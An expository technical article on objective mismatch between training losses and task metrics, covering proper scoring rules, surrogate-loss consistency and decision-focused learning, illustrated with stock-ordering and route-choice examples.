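# Training losses and task performance in learned prediction and control systems

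## Training losses, task metrics and how they come apart

A loss measures how badly a system's predictions fit a set of training examples, and training adjusts the system to make the loss small. A task metric measures how well the trained system does its job. For example, it might measure whether a hospital's patients are ranked in the right order of urgency, whether a shop has the right number of umbrellas in stock, or whether a passenger in a self-driving car arrives unharmed. Developers usually train the system on a loss, such as the average squared error of a forecast, rather than on the task metric itself, and count on the metric improving as the loss falls.

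Improving the training loss usually improves the task metric. When it does not do so reliably, the problem is called objective mismatch, a term best known from research on learned models in control. Objective mismatch can arise in systems that only predict and in systems that act. A system that acts follows a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that maps its observations to its actions.

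### Why training rarely uses the task metric

Most training uses gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each of the system's internal numbers (its parameters) moved slightly, then moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work with classification accuracy, because a tiny change in a parameter almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the count of errors stays flat and then jumps. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) note in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* that classification and ranking metrics are generally discrete in this way. Searching for the fewest errors without gradients is computationally intractable for many families of functions, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*.

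Another obstacle is the resources that testing requires. Developers can test a driving policy open-loop, by comparing its predictions with recordings, using little more than computing power. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what happens next, so developers need a simulator or a car. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, describe a milder case from oncology, where a large image network learns to predict how long patients will survive. Computing the ranking metric on all the held-out patients takes too much computation to do after every pass through the data, so the developers watch the loss instead.

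Sometimes developers cannot measure the metric during training. A shop, for example, learns whether a recommendation led to a sale only after showing it to a customer. In such cases developers train on a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they want, as clicks might stand in for satisfaction. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) reports that gains on recorded data frequently fail to turn into gains online. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective stops improving or falls.

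### What minimises each loss

Suppose a drive takes 10 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, and nothing observable beforehand distinguishes the slow days. The travel time a model should predict depends on the loss.

Squared error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and its average over many cases is the mean squared error. For a prediction $x$ and an uncertain outcome $Y$, the expected value splits in two:

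$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $x$, so the best prediction is the mean. Here the mean is 15 minutes, a journey time that never occurs. When the model receives an input, such as the weather, the same algebra applies to the days with that input, and the best prediction is the conditional mean.

Absolute error is smallest at a different prediction, the median, which is 10 minutes for this drive. Raising the prediction by a minute adds a minute of error on each day the drive is shorter than predicted and removes a minute on each day it is longer. These effects balance when half the probability lies on each side of the prediction.

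Log loss, or cross-entropy, applies to models that output probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. Its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so the minimiser here is the whole distribution, 0.9 for 10 minutes and 0.1 for 60 minutes. When the examples are independent, minimising log loss is the same as maximising likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the whole dataset.

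The mean is what a driver needs to add up travel time over a year, but a driver with a train to catch in 20 minutes needs to know the 0.1 probability of missing it, which a prediction of 15 or 10 minutes doesn't include.

Changing the error measure can reverse a comparison between forecasters. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates a volatile asset price and three people forecasting it over 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process that generates the price and always reports its true conditional mean. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest mean squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has a slightly lower mean absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97, and a mean absolute percentage error about one-eighteenth as large.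 When the error is measured as a fraction of the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist does best.

Gneiting added a forecaster who has the same knowledge as the statistician but also knows the score in advance and reports whatever number minimises it. This forecaster did best, or tied with the statistician, on all four scores, so the statistician's knowledge was not at fault. For absolute error, the forecaster reported the median, a little under half the mean, which reduced the error to 0.86. The remedy is to specify the score beforehand or to say which feature of the distribution the forecaster should report.

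### Proper scoring rules

A forecaster who reports a whole distribution avoids that choice, provided the score rewards honesty. Let $S(P,y)$ be the penalty for forecasting the distribution $P$ when $y$ happens, and let $S(P,Q)$ be its expected value when outcomes really follow $Q$. The score is a proper scoring rule if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, so that no forecast beats the true distribution on average. It is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the theory; log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1.

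Many natural-looking scores fail the condition. For example, if the true chance of rain is 0.7 and the penalty is the absolute difference $|p-y|$ between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p = 0.7-0.4p$. This is lowest when the forecaster announces certain rain ($p=1$).

A proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the true probabilities, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing, and one engineer estimates the chance at 0.01% while another estimates it at 5%. The expected Brier score exceeds its minimum by 0.0001 for the low estimate and 0.0016 for the high one, so the low estimate scores better. Expected log loss exceeds its minimum by 0.036 for the low estimate and 0.025 for the high one, so the high estimate scores better. The rankings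 differ because log loss grows without limit as the stated probability of an event that happens approaches zero, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Someone insuring the machine would probably prefer log loss, but both rules are proper, so propriety gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Surrogate losses and consistency

A surrogate loss is an easily optimised loss that developers use in place of a metric that is hard to optimise. The best-understood case is classification into two classes. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the model outputs a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The margin $yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right. The error count adds 1 when the margin is zero or less and 0 otherwise, so it is a step function of the margin. The usual surrogates replace the step with a convex, or bowl-shaped, curve $\varphi$ that slopes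 downward at a margin of zero. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-\alpha)$ for a margin $\alpha$, and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, $e^{-\alpha}$. Log loss has a similar shape.

Does minimising the curve also minimise the errors? The standard way to put this uses regret, which is how much worse a decision or policy does than the best available one. A surrogate is consistent with a metric if driving its own regret to zero also drives regret on the metric to zero. Bartlett and colleagues found exactly which surrogates have this property for classification error. They are the classification-calibrated ones: for any input whose class is not a coin flip, forcing the score to have the wrong sign must make the expected surrogate loss strictly higher. Write $R(f)$ for the error rate and $R_\varphi(f)$ for the expected surrogate loss, with stars for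 the best attainable values. Then there is a function $\psi$, which one can compute from $\varphi$, such that

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*.$$

For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$ on the range from 0 to 1, so a model within 0.01 of the best hinge loss is within one percentage point of the best error rate. For the exponential loss, $\psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so a model within 0.01 of the best exponential loss is only guaranteed to be within about 14 percentage points of the best error rate.

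A convex surrogate loss is consistent for classification if and only if it has a negative derivative at a margin of zero, so a kink there breaks consistency. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to $e^{-2\alpha}$ for margins $\alpha$ up to zero and $e^{-\alpha}$ above. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but for any input whose likelier class has a probability between one half and two thirds, its expected value is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favors neither class.

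The inequality applies to the whole population and compares $f$ with the best of all measurable functions. A training run uses a finite sample and a restricted family of models, and the model in that family with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors. Consistency also applies only in the limit. In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu and colleagues give the example of a recommender that gets better at sorting the tail of its list but worse at sorting the top. Its score on a metric that counts all pairs equally goes up while clicks go down.

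With more than two classes, log loss on softmax probabilities (scores exponentiated and rescaled to sum to 1) is still consistent with accuracy. It is also consistent with getting the right answer into the top $k$, and with discounted cumulative gain, a common measure of search quality, when each item is either relevant or irrelevant.

Some other ranking metrics have no consistent convex surrogate. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, proved this for average precision, expected reciprocal rank and pairwise disagreement when a model assigns each item one score and items are sorted by score.

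The argument is easiest to see for expected reciprocal rank, which models a user who reads down the list and stops when satisfied. Suppose an ambiguous search word returns three results. With probability 0.6 the user intends one meaning, for which A and B are both relevant, and with probability 0.4 the other, for which only C is relevant. The best list covers both meanings early, in the order A, C, B. The order B, C, A is equally good because A and B are interchangeable, and every other order is worse. A consistent surrogate must therefore come arbitrarily close to its minimum both at scores that produce A, C, B and at scores that produce B, C, A. If the surrogate is convex, every blend of two near-optimal sets of scores is also near-optimal. Some blend gives A and B equal scores, with C above both, below both or level with them. Each case permits a list with A and B next to each other, which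 is worse than the best order. A convex surrogate can therefore be minimized while the ranking is wrong, however much data there is.

Developers can still use a non-convex surrogate, which can follow the metric more closely but is harder to optimise. They can also estimate the probabilities of the different relevance judgements and compute the best list from them, without requiring the list to come from a single sort.

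### The case for likelihood

Estimating probabilities first and choosing an answer afterwards also works well for tasks other than ranking. De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026), in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*, give an example in which a chemist wants to identify a molecule from its spectrum. A model describes each candidate by a fingerprint, a string of bits that record which substructures are present. Four candidates have fingerprints 11000, 10100, 10010 and 11001, with probabilities 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The answer most likely to name the right molecule is 11001. The answer with the most bits expected to be correct is 10000, which belongs to none of the four candidates. The answer with the highest expected cosine similarity is 11111. All three answers can be computed from the same probabilities, but a model that had learned only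 the best single bits could not recover the other two.

The strongest general argument for likelihood puts a number on this. Let $q$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $p$ the model's. The expected log loss of the model exceeds the lowest attainable value by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)},$$

which comes out in nats when the logarithm is natural. Now take any score $s(y)$ that lies between 0 and $R$. Its expected value under the model and its expected value under the truth can differ by at most $R$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest disagreement between $p$ and $q$ about the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Together,

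$$\big|\mathbb{E}_p[s]-\mathbb{E}_q[s]\big| \le R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

A model 0.02 nats from the true distribution therefore has an error in the expected score of at most 10% of $R$. The divergence does not depend on the score, so the same bound holds for every score in that range, including scores chosen after training. If someone takes the action that the model predicts will score highest, the model may overestimate that action's score by up to 10% of $R$ and underestimate the best action's by up to 10%, so the regret is at most 20% of $R$. A low squared error gives no comparable bound, because the mean does not determine the expected value of other functions of the outcome.

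The bound assumes that the data in use come from the same distribution as the data on which the divergence is small. When the model conditions on inputs, the divergence is an average over inputs, so the model can be badly wrong on a rare kind of input without raising the divergence much. The score must also have a finite range $R$, and the bound is useful only if $R$ is modest. If the typical stake is ten dollars and the worst case is a million, 10% of $R$ is about 100,000 dollars, far more than the typical stake.

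The fitted model must also have a low divergence, which cannot be determined from the loss alone. A log loss of 2 nats could be 1.98 nats of randomness in the outcomes plus 0.02 nats of divergence. It could also be 1 nat of each, in which case the limit is 71% of $R$. A low divergence is harder to reach for long outputs because divergence adds up over steps. Fifty steps at 0.02 nats each add up to 1 nat for the whole sequence.

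### Loss as a gauge of performance

Except when loss is low, loss and task performance can vary quite independently. For example, if two routes to the same place take 10 and 12 minutes, a model that predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes has a mean squared error of 1.6 but picks the slower route. A model that predicts 20 and 30 minutes has a mean squared error of 212 and still picks the faster route, because the choice depends only on which prediction is smaller.

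A small enough squared error does guarantee the right choice here. A model reverses the order of the two routes only if its errors on them differ by more than 2 minutes. The smallest mean squared error at which this can happen is about 1, when the model misses by about a minute on each route in opposite directions. Any model with a mean squared error below 1 therefore picks the faster route, while a model above 1 may pick either.

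In the survival models that Chen and colleagues studied, the training loss can also improve without improving the task metric. Their metric, the concordance index, is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Multiplying every risk score by the same positive number changes the likelihood but not the index, because the order stays the same. Chen and colleagues prove that every strictly proper survival likelihood has some direction in which the loss falls and the index is unchanged. Across eighteen datasets, they measured the rank correlation between improvements in the loss and improvements in the index during the second half of training. It ranged from slightly negative to about 0.53 for likelihood losses, and from 0.96 to 0.99 for a loss they built as a smoothed count of misordered pairs.

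Yet the finished models ranked patients about equally well whichever loss they were trained on. Training on likelihood worked well for producing a ranking, but the likelihood at a given point in training was a poor measure of how good the ranking was at that point. This matters when developers choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared choosing checkpoints by task metric with choosing them by loss, using 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. When training ran to its planned end, picking the checkpoint with the best held-out metric often did as well as picking by held-out loss, or better. When the same criterion also decided when to stop training, the metric sometimes did worse. This may be because a metric that moves in steps can stay flat for a while before improving, which can trigger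 the stopping rule too early.

### Four sources of a gap

A model class is well-specified if it contains the process that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise. A misspecified class may contain no model close to that process. Training must then leave some error, and the loss determines where that error falls, even if the task cannot tolerate it there.

The loss and the task can also weight the same error differently. In the two-route example, errors of 1.5 minutes and 1 minute in opposite directions changed the choice of route, while errors of 10 and 18 minutes in the same direction did not. Developers can instead train the model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Researchers have compared the regret bounds for this approach with those for likelihood-based training.

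Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. A low training loss does not limit how large the system's errors can be on the new data. One response is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new data, but the training set must contain such examples.

Finally, the training target may omit something that people want. Even if a model predicts clicks perfectly, for the right readers and with every error correctly weighted, its predictions don't show whether those readers were glad they clicked.

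## Predictions handed to an optimiser

Many organisations use two programs to make a decision. A model first predicts unknown quantities, such as next week's demand or tomorrow's travel times. A solver then treats the predictions as correct and finds the best option that satisfies a set of constraints. Companies plan delivery routes, power generation and investment portfolios this way.

Developers usually train the model on squared error or log loss and use the solver only after training. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model on the quality of the decisions that its predictions lead to, so the loss and the task metric are the same. Whether this helps depends mostly on whether the model is well-specified, and the method also has drawbacks.

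The task metric here is the regret of the decision. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, define regret as the true cost of the chosen decision minus the lowest cost available to someone who knew the true values in advance. Statisticians more often compare the decision with the best one available to someone who knows the probabilities of the outcomes but not the outcome itself. If $f(w,z)$ is the cost of decision $w$ when the outcome is $z$, the expected cost and the regret are

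$$V(w)=\mathbb{E}[f(w,z)], \qquad R(w)=V(w)-V(w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the decision with the lowest expected cost. A shop that knows its demand distribution perfectly still has unsold stock in most weeks, and the statistical definition does not count that cost as regret.

### Three procedures

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of making a decision from $n$ records of past outcomes. Two of them use a family of distributions $P_\theta$, such as the normal distributions. For each value of the parameters $\theta$, the decision $w_\theta$ is the one that would be best if $P_\theta$ were the true distribution.

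Likelihood fitting, or estimate-then-optimise, first finds the $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood of the records, without using the cost function. The solver then computes $w_\theta$.

Task-based fitting, or integrated estimation-optimisation, uses the cost function from the start. For each candidate $\theta$ it computes $w_\theta$, works out what that decision would have cost on each past record, and takes the average. It keeps the $\theta$ with the lowest average,

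$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(w_\theta, z_i),$$

and the decision is $w_{\hat\theta}$.

Sample optimisation, usually called sample average approximation, uses no model. It picks the decision $w$ that would have had the lowest average cost on the records. This is the simplest procedure, but it is awkward when the decision should depend on features such as the weather, because it must then find a function from features to decisions. For this to work, the user must first restrict the search to a class of functions, such as linear ones.

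### A stock-ordering example

Suppose a depot orders a spare part once a week. Weekly demand $D$ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 units. Each unit of shortage costs 99 dollars and each unit left over costs 1 dollar. The leftover stock equals $w-D$ plus any shortage, so the expected weekly cost of ordering $w$ units is

$$V(w)=w-100+100\,\mathbb{E}[\max(D-w,0)]=w-100+10{,}000\,e^{-w/100}.$$

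The expected cost is lowest when the chance of a shortage is 1%. At that point, one more unit has a 99% chance of costing a dollar and a 1% chance of saving 99 dollars, so the expected loss and saving are equal. The best order is $100\ln 100$, or about 460 units, and its expected cost is about 460 dollars a week.

Suppose the developer assumes that demand is normally distributed. With plenty of data, likelihood fitting correctly finds a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100. The 99th percentile of that normal distribution is 333, so the depot orders 333 units. Demand exceeds this in 3.6% of weeks instead of 1%, and the expected cost is 592 dollars. The regret is about 131 dollars a week, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

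Task-based fitting selects a normal distribution whose 99th percentile is a good order. Many combinations of mean and standard deviation put that percentile at 460, including a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 155. This example distribution describes demand less accurately than the likelihood fit and implies a 26% chance that demand is negative. But the order depends only on the 99th percentile, so the depot orders 460 units and the regret is zero.

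The comparison changes if the developer assumes an exponential distribution, which is correct here. Both fitting methods then approach an order of 460 as data accumulate. Likelihood fitting estimates the mean from all the records and multiplies it by 4.6. Task-based fitting sets the order so that about 1% of past demands exceed it, so its order depends heavily on a few of the largest records. In large samples, the variance of the order is about $212{,}000/n$ for likelihood fitting and $990{,}000/n$ for task-based fitting, which is 4.7 times as much.

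With only 50 records, task-based fitting sets the order to the largest demand recorded. The expected weekly cost, averaged over possible sets of records, is 546 dollars, compared with 483 for likelihood fitting. The 546 dollars is still less than the 592 dollars that the likelihood-fitted normal distribution costs with unlimited data.

### Well-specified models

The advantage of likelihood in the exponential case is an instance of a general theorem. Elmachtoub and colleagues assume that the family contains the true distribution. They also assume that the expected cost is smooth, with a single lowest point around which it curves upward in every direction, and that each procedure solves its own optimisation problem almost exactly. Under these conditions the regret of all three procedures shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$. Multiplying the regret by $n$ therefore gives a quantity whose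 distribution settles down as $n$ grows. Calling these limiting distributions $G$, the theorem is

$$G_{\text{likelihood}} \preceq G_{\text{task}} \preceq G_{\text{sample}},$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $P(X>t)\le P(Y>t)$ for every threshold $t$. This relation, first-order stochastic dominance, is much stronger than a comparison of averages. Likelihood fitting is at least as good for a manager who cares about the average week and for one who cares only about avoiding very large losses.

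The reason is that near the best decision the cost curve is shaped like a bowl, so the regret is roughly a quadratic function of the error in the parameters:

$$R(w_{\hat\theta})\approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $H$ measures how steeply the cost rises around it. $H$ does not depend on how $\hat\theta$ was found, so the method whose estimate varies less has lower regret. The Cramér–Rao bound sets a lower limit on the variance of an estimate, and maximum likelihood reaches that limit in large samples. In the stock example, the expected regret is about 0.005 times the variance of the order. With 1,000 records, that is roughly 1 dollar a week for likelihood fitting and 5 dollars a week for task-based fitting.

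Task-based fitting does at least as well as sample optimisation because the model restricts it to decisions that would be best for some member of the family, which reduces the effect of noise. If each decision corresponds to exactly one parameter value, the restriction has no effect and the two methods perform equally. This happens in the exponential example, because any order quantity is the 99th percentile of some exponential distribution.

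Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the result to problems with constraints and to decisions that depend on features, but the conditions still exclude much of modern practice. In its basic form, the theorem requires at least as many decision variables as parameters, and the best parameter value must be unique. Neural networks can usually produce the same predictions with many parameter settings, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

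### Misspecified models

When the family doesn't contain the true distribution, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved this in the same 2023 paper. As data accumulate, the regret of sample optimisation still goes to zero, while the regrets of the two model-based methods approach constants:

$$\kappa_{\text{likelihood}} \ge \kappa_{\text{task}} \ge 0.$$

With unlimited data, task-based fitting selects the member of the family that leads to the cheapest decision. Likelihood fitting selects the member closest to the truth in KL divergence, which may lead to a different decision but never a cheaper one. For the depot's normal distribution, the constants are 131 dollars and zero.

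Two years later, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, found a second advantage of task-based fitting. They split the regret into a constant and two terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Task-based fitting has the smaller constant, and its $1/\sqrt{n}$ term is zero because the cost is flat to first order at the parameter value it converges to. Likelihood fitting generally converges to a value where the cost is not flat, so small errors in the parameters change the cost roughly in proportion to their size.

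When the depot orders 333 units, each extra unit would reduce the expected weekly cost by about 2.60 dollars. With 1,000 records, the likelihood-fitted order varies by about 13 units from one dataset to another, so the expected weekly cost varies by about 33 dollars, on top of the 131 dollars of permanent regret.

In this example, with 1,000 records, task-based fitting costs an extra 4 dollars a week when the family is right, whereas likelihood costs an extra 131 dollars when the family is wrong. This favours task-based fitting when the developer doesn't trust the model. But the developer could also remove the loss by choosing a better family. A histogram of weekly demand would show that it is far from normal, and after switching to an exponential distribution, the developer would do better with likelihood.

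The developer could also compare the methods on held-out records, but this can take a lot of data. Ordering 333 instead of 460 saves money in most weeks and loses a great deal in a few. The weekly difference averages 131 dollars but has a standard deviation of about 1,600, so the developer would need about 600 held-out weeks before the average difference was typically two standard errors from zero.

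### Slightly wrong models

The 2023 theorems imply that likelihood is the best training loss of those compared if the model family is exactly right, but with enough data it is the worst if the family is wrong by any amount that affects the decision. Real models are nearly always a little wrong, so a developer needs to know how wrong a model can be before likelihood stops being the best choice.

Elmachtoub and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of a large regret at a given sample size. If the model is nearly well-specified, likelihood fitting can still make very large regrets less common than task-based fitting does, apart from an error term that vanishes as data accumulate. At regrets just above the task-based constant, however, task-based fitting can have the advantage. Likelihood fitting's advantage is also limited to the $1/n$ term, so the two bigger terms outweigh it when the misspecification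 is larger.

*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) studies the same region by letting the misspecification shrink as the sample grows. It places the true distribution at a distance of about $1/n^{\alpha}$ from the model family. Sampling error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\alpha$ determines which of the two is larger. The shrinking distance is a mathematical device that keeps both sources of error in the analysis, since otherwise one would dominate the other in a large sample.

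When misspecification and sampling error are of similar size, the expected regret, multiplied by $n$, approaches the sum of a variance part and a bias part:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[N^\top K N]+\tfrac{1}{2}b^\top K b.$$

Here $N$ is the random error in the decision, $b$ is the systematic error caused by the wrong model, and $K$ measures how steeply the cost rises around the best decision. Likelihood fitting has the smallest variance term and the largest bias term. Sample optimisation has no bias term but the largest variance term, and task-based fitting is between the two on both. Any of the three methods can have the lowest total.

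| Misspecification compared with sampling error | Likelihood fitting | Task-based fitting | Sample optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
| Similar | Most bias, least variance | Middle on both | No bias, most variance |
| Larger | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

The rankings allow ties. Lan and colleagues tested them in simulations of a shop that stocks several products, with a cost of 5 per unit left over and 1 per unit short. The model assumed that demand for product $j$ was normal with mean $j\theta$ and variance 1, so a single parameter determined every order. They distorted the true demand distribution in two ways and by three amounts. Likelihood had the lowest regret when the distortion was mild, and sample optimisation had the lowest when it was severe. In the intermediate case, task-based fitting had the lowest regret, which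 is consistent with the theory but not guaranteed by it.

The effect of a model's error on decisions depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Lan and colleagues give an example in which the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and the true density is a standard normal density multiplied by $1+tz$, with negative values set to zero. The true distribution isn't normal for any positive $t$, but for small $t$ it is nearly a normal distribution with mean $t$, which the model can represent. Likelihood fitting therefore compensates for the error by adjusting the mean, and the decision has no bias to first order. A model can fail a statistical test of its shape and still lead to good decisions.

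### Training on regret when costs are linear

The theorems assume that someone can find the parameters with the lowest task cost. For a neural network, finding them means following gradients, but for a large class of problems the gradient of regret is useless.

In a linear program, the cost is a weighted sum of the decision variables, and the constraints are also linear. Shortest paths, matching and many resource allocation problems take this form. The allowed decisions form a polyhedron, and at least one of its corners is always an optimal decision. A small change in the predicted costs usually leaves the solver at the same corner, so regret, like the error count in classification, stays constant and then jumps when the solver moves to a different corner.

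Mandi and colleagues give the example of choosing between two items worth 2.5 and 3 when there is room for only one. The regret is 0.5 if the first item has the higher prediction and zero if the second does. At predictions of 2.5 and 2, the gradient of the regret is therefore zero, so gradient descent does not change the predictions.

Linear costs also favour ordinary training, because the expected cost of a decision then depends on the uncertain costs only through their conditional means, which squared error targets. A model flexible enough to learn these means therefore leads to optimal decisions even if its training ignores the task. Hu, Kallus and Mao showed that when the model is well specified, ordinary training can reach low regret much faster than task-based training, as Elmachtoub and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper.

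A least-squares fit can lead to poor decisions when the model can't follow the conditional mean everywhere. Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, which shares its title with the survey, gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$, such as travel conditions. The best choice changes near $x=1$. A least-squares fit matches the data well overall but crosses a cost of 1 near $x=4$, so it gives the wrong route for $x$ between about 1 and 4. A second fit has a larger prediction error but crosses at about the right place. Data from beyond $x=4$ mostly improve predictions where the choice is already clear.

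Researchers have developed several ways to get a usable gradient in such cases. Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods of decision-focused learning on seven problems, and they sort the gradient-based ones into four groups. Methods in the first group differentiate the solver's answer directly, which works when the cost is suitably curved. Those in the second add a curved term to a linear problem to smooth it. Those in the third perturb the predictions at random and measure how the decisions respond. Those in the fourth replace regret with a surrogate loss.

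The best-known surrogate is SPO+, by Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas. The name comes from "smart predict, then optimise". Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs, $S$ the set of allowed decisions and $w^*(c)$ the best decision for costs $c$. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w\in S}\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

It is convex in the prediction and never smaller than the regret. A usable slope (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has kinks) is

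$$2\big(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big),$$

which takes one solver call to compute if $w^*(c)$ is already stored.

The formula is easier to understand for two routes that really take 10 and 12 minutes. Let $g$ be the predicted time of the second route minus that of the first. The regret is 2 minutes when $g$ is negative and zero when it is positive. Working through the formula gives

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}=2\max(0,1-g).$$

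This is twice the hinge loss, applied to the predicted gap between the routes. If the model predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes, $g$ is $-0.5$ and the loss is 3. Minimising the loss lowers the first prediction and raises the second until the first route is predicted to be at least a minute faster. The loss is then zero, even if both predictions are far from the true times. Elmachtoub and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that SPO+ is consistent with regret under some assumptions.

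Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, calculate the gradient of regret directly. They consider decisions that minimise $\phi(w)+\hat c^\top w$ under linear constraints, where $\phi$ is a known, curved cost. Some constraints are binding, meaning that the decision is right at their limit. As long as the same constraints stay binding, a small change in the predictions can only move the decision along them. Let $J$ be the matrix of binding constraints and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\phi$. The gradient of regret with respect to the predictions is then

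$$\nabla R = P(\hat c-c), \qquad P=H^{-1}-H^{-1}J^\top(JH^{-1}J^\top)^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

The vector $\hat c-c$ is the prediction error, which is also the gradient of half the squared error. Multiplying by $P$ removes the part of the error that can't affect the decision and enlarges the rest in directions where the objective is nearly flat, because an error of a given size moves the decision furthest there.

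For example, suppose a dispatcher splits traffic between the two routes in shares that add up to 1, and the congestion cost is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared shares. If the predictions are 11.5 and 11 minutes, the errors are 1.5 and $-1$. The projection removes their average, 0.25, because an error common to both routes doesn't affect the split. The gradient is then $1.25/\lambda$ for the first route and $-1.25/\lambda$ for the second, so training lowers the first prediction and raises the second, as it does with SPO+.

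The formula requires $\phi$ to be strictly curved and the binding constraints to be independent, each with a nonzero multiplier. Linear programs have no curvature, so Lee and colleagues add some by setting $H$ to a multiple of the identity matrix. This gives the gradient of a smoothed problem, not of the original regret. Flat regions can remain even after smoothing. If the dispatcher sends all the traffic down one route, the binding constraints fix the decision, and the projected gradient is zero however large the error.

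Lee and colleagues tested the method on synthetic linear programs and on a real-world problem with quadratic costs. They report lower regret and more efficient training than competing methods in most settings. Training is more efficient because the method solves a small system of equations for the binding constraints instead of differentiating through the solver or calling it again.

### The costs of training on the task

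Even the projection method has to solve the decision problem once for each training example on every pass through the data. With 10,000 examples and 100 passes, that is a million solver calls. Ordinary training makes no solver calls, because the problem is solved only when someone has to make a decision. Mandi and colleagues describe the computational burden as significant even for small, easy problems. For large scheduling or routing problems with whole-number variables, finding an exact solution at each step may be impossible.

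Two ways to save computation are to train a neural network to imitate the solver and to learn a fast approximation to the regret. Liu warns that an imitation solver's errors feed back into the training objective, so any guarantee must account for both these errors and the limited data.

A model trained on one task may also do badly on another. Suppose the depot finds a cheaper emergency supplier, so that each unit short costs 9 dollars instead of 99. The best order is now the 90th percentile of demand, which is 230 units, and its expected cost is 230 dollars a week. The normal distribution fitted by likelihood, with a standard deviation of 100, gives an order of 228 units, which costs almost exactly the minimum. The one fitted to the old task, with a standard deviation of 155, gives an order of 299 units, which costs 249 dollars a week.

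The depot can retrain the model if it still has the data. Retraining is harder when several departments use the same forecast with different costs, or when prices change every day. A well-fitted probability model can work for all of these costs and prices, whereas task-based training may require a separate model for each.

Corrupted data can harm either approach. Suppose the developer correctly assumes an exponential distribution and shortages again cost 99 dollars a unit, but 2% of the depot's records wrongly show a demand of 1,000 units. Task-based fitting sets the order at the 99th percentile of the records, which is 1,000 units, and the expected cost is about 900 dollars a week. Likelihood fitting estimates a mean of 118 and orders 543 units, for an expected cost of 487 dollars a week.

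If instead 0.5% of the records wrongly show a demand of 10,000, task-based fitting leads to an order of 529 units and a cost of 480 dollars. The size of the false values doesn't affect this order, because there are too few of them to fill the top 1%. Likelihood fitting uses the average, which is sensitive to their size, so it leads to an order of 688 units and a cost of 599 dollars. Errors harm task-based fitting more than likelihood fitting when they are common in the part of the data that determines the decision, and less when they are rare but enormous.

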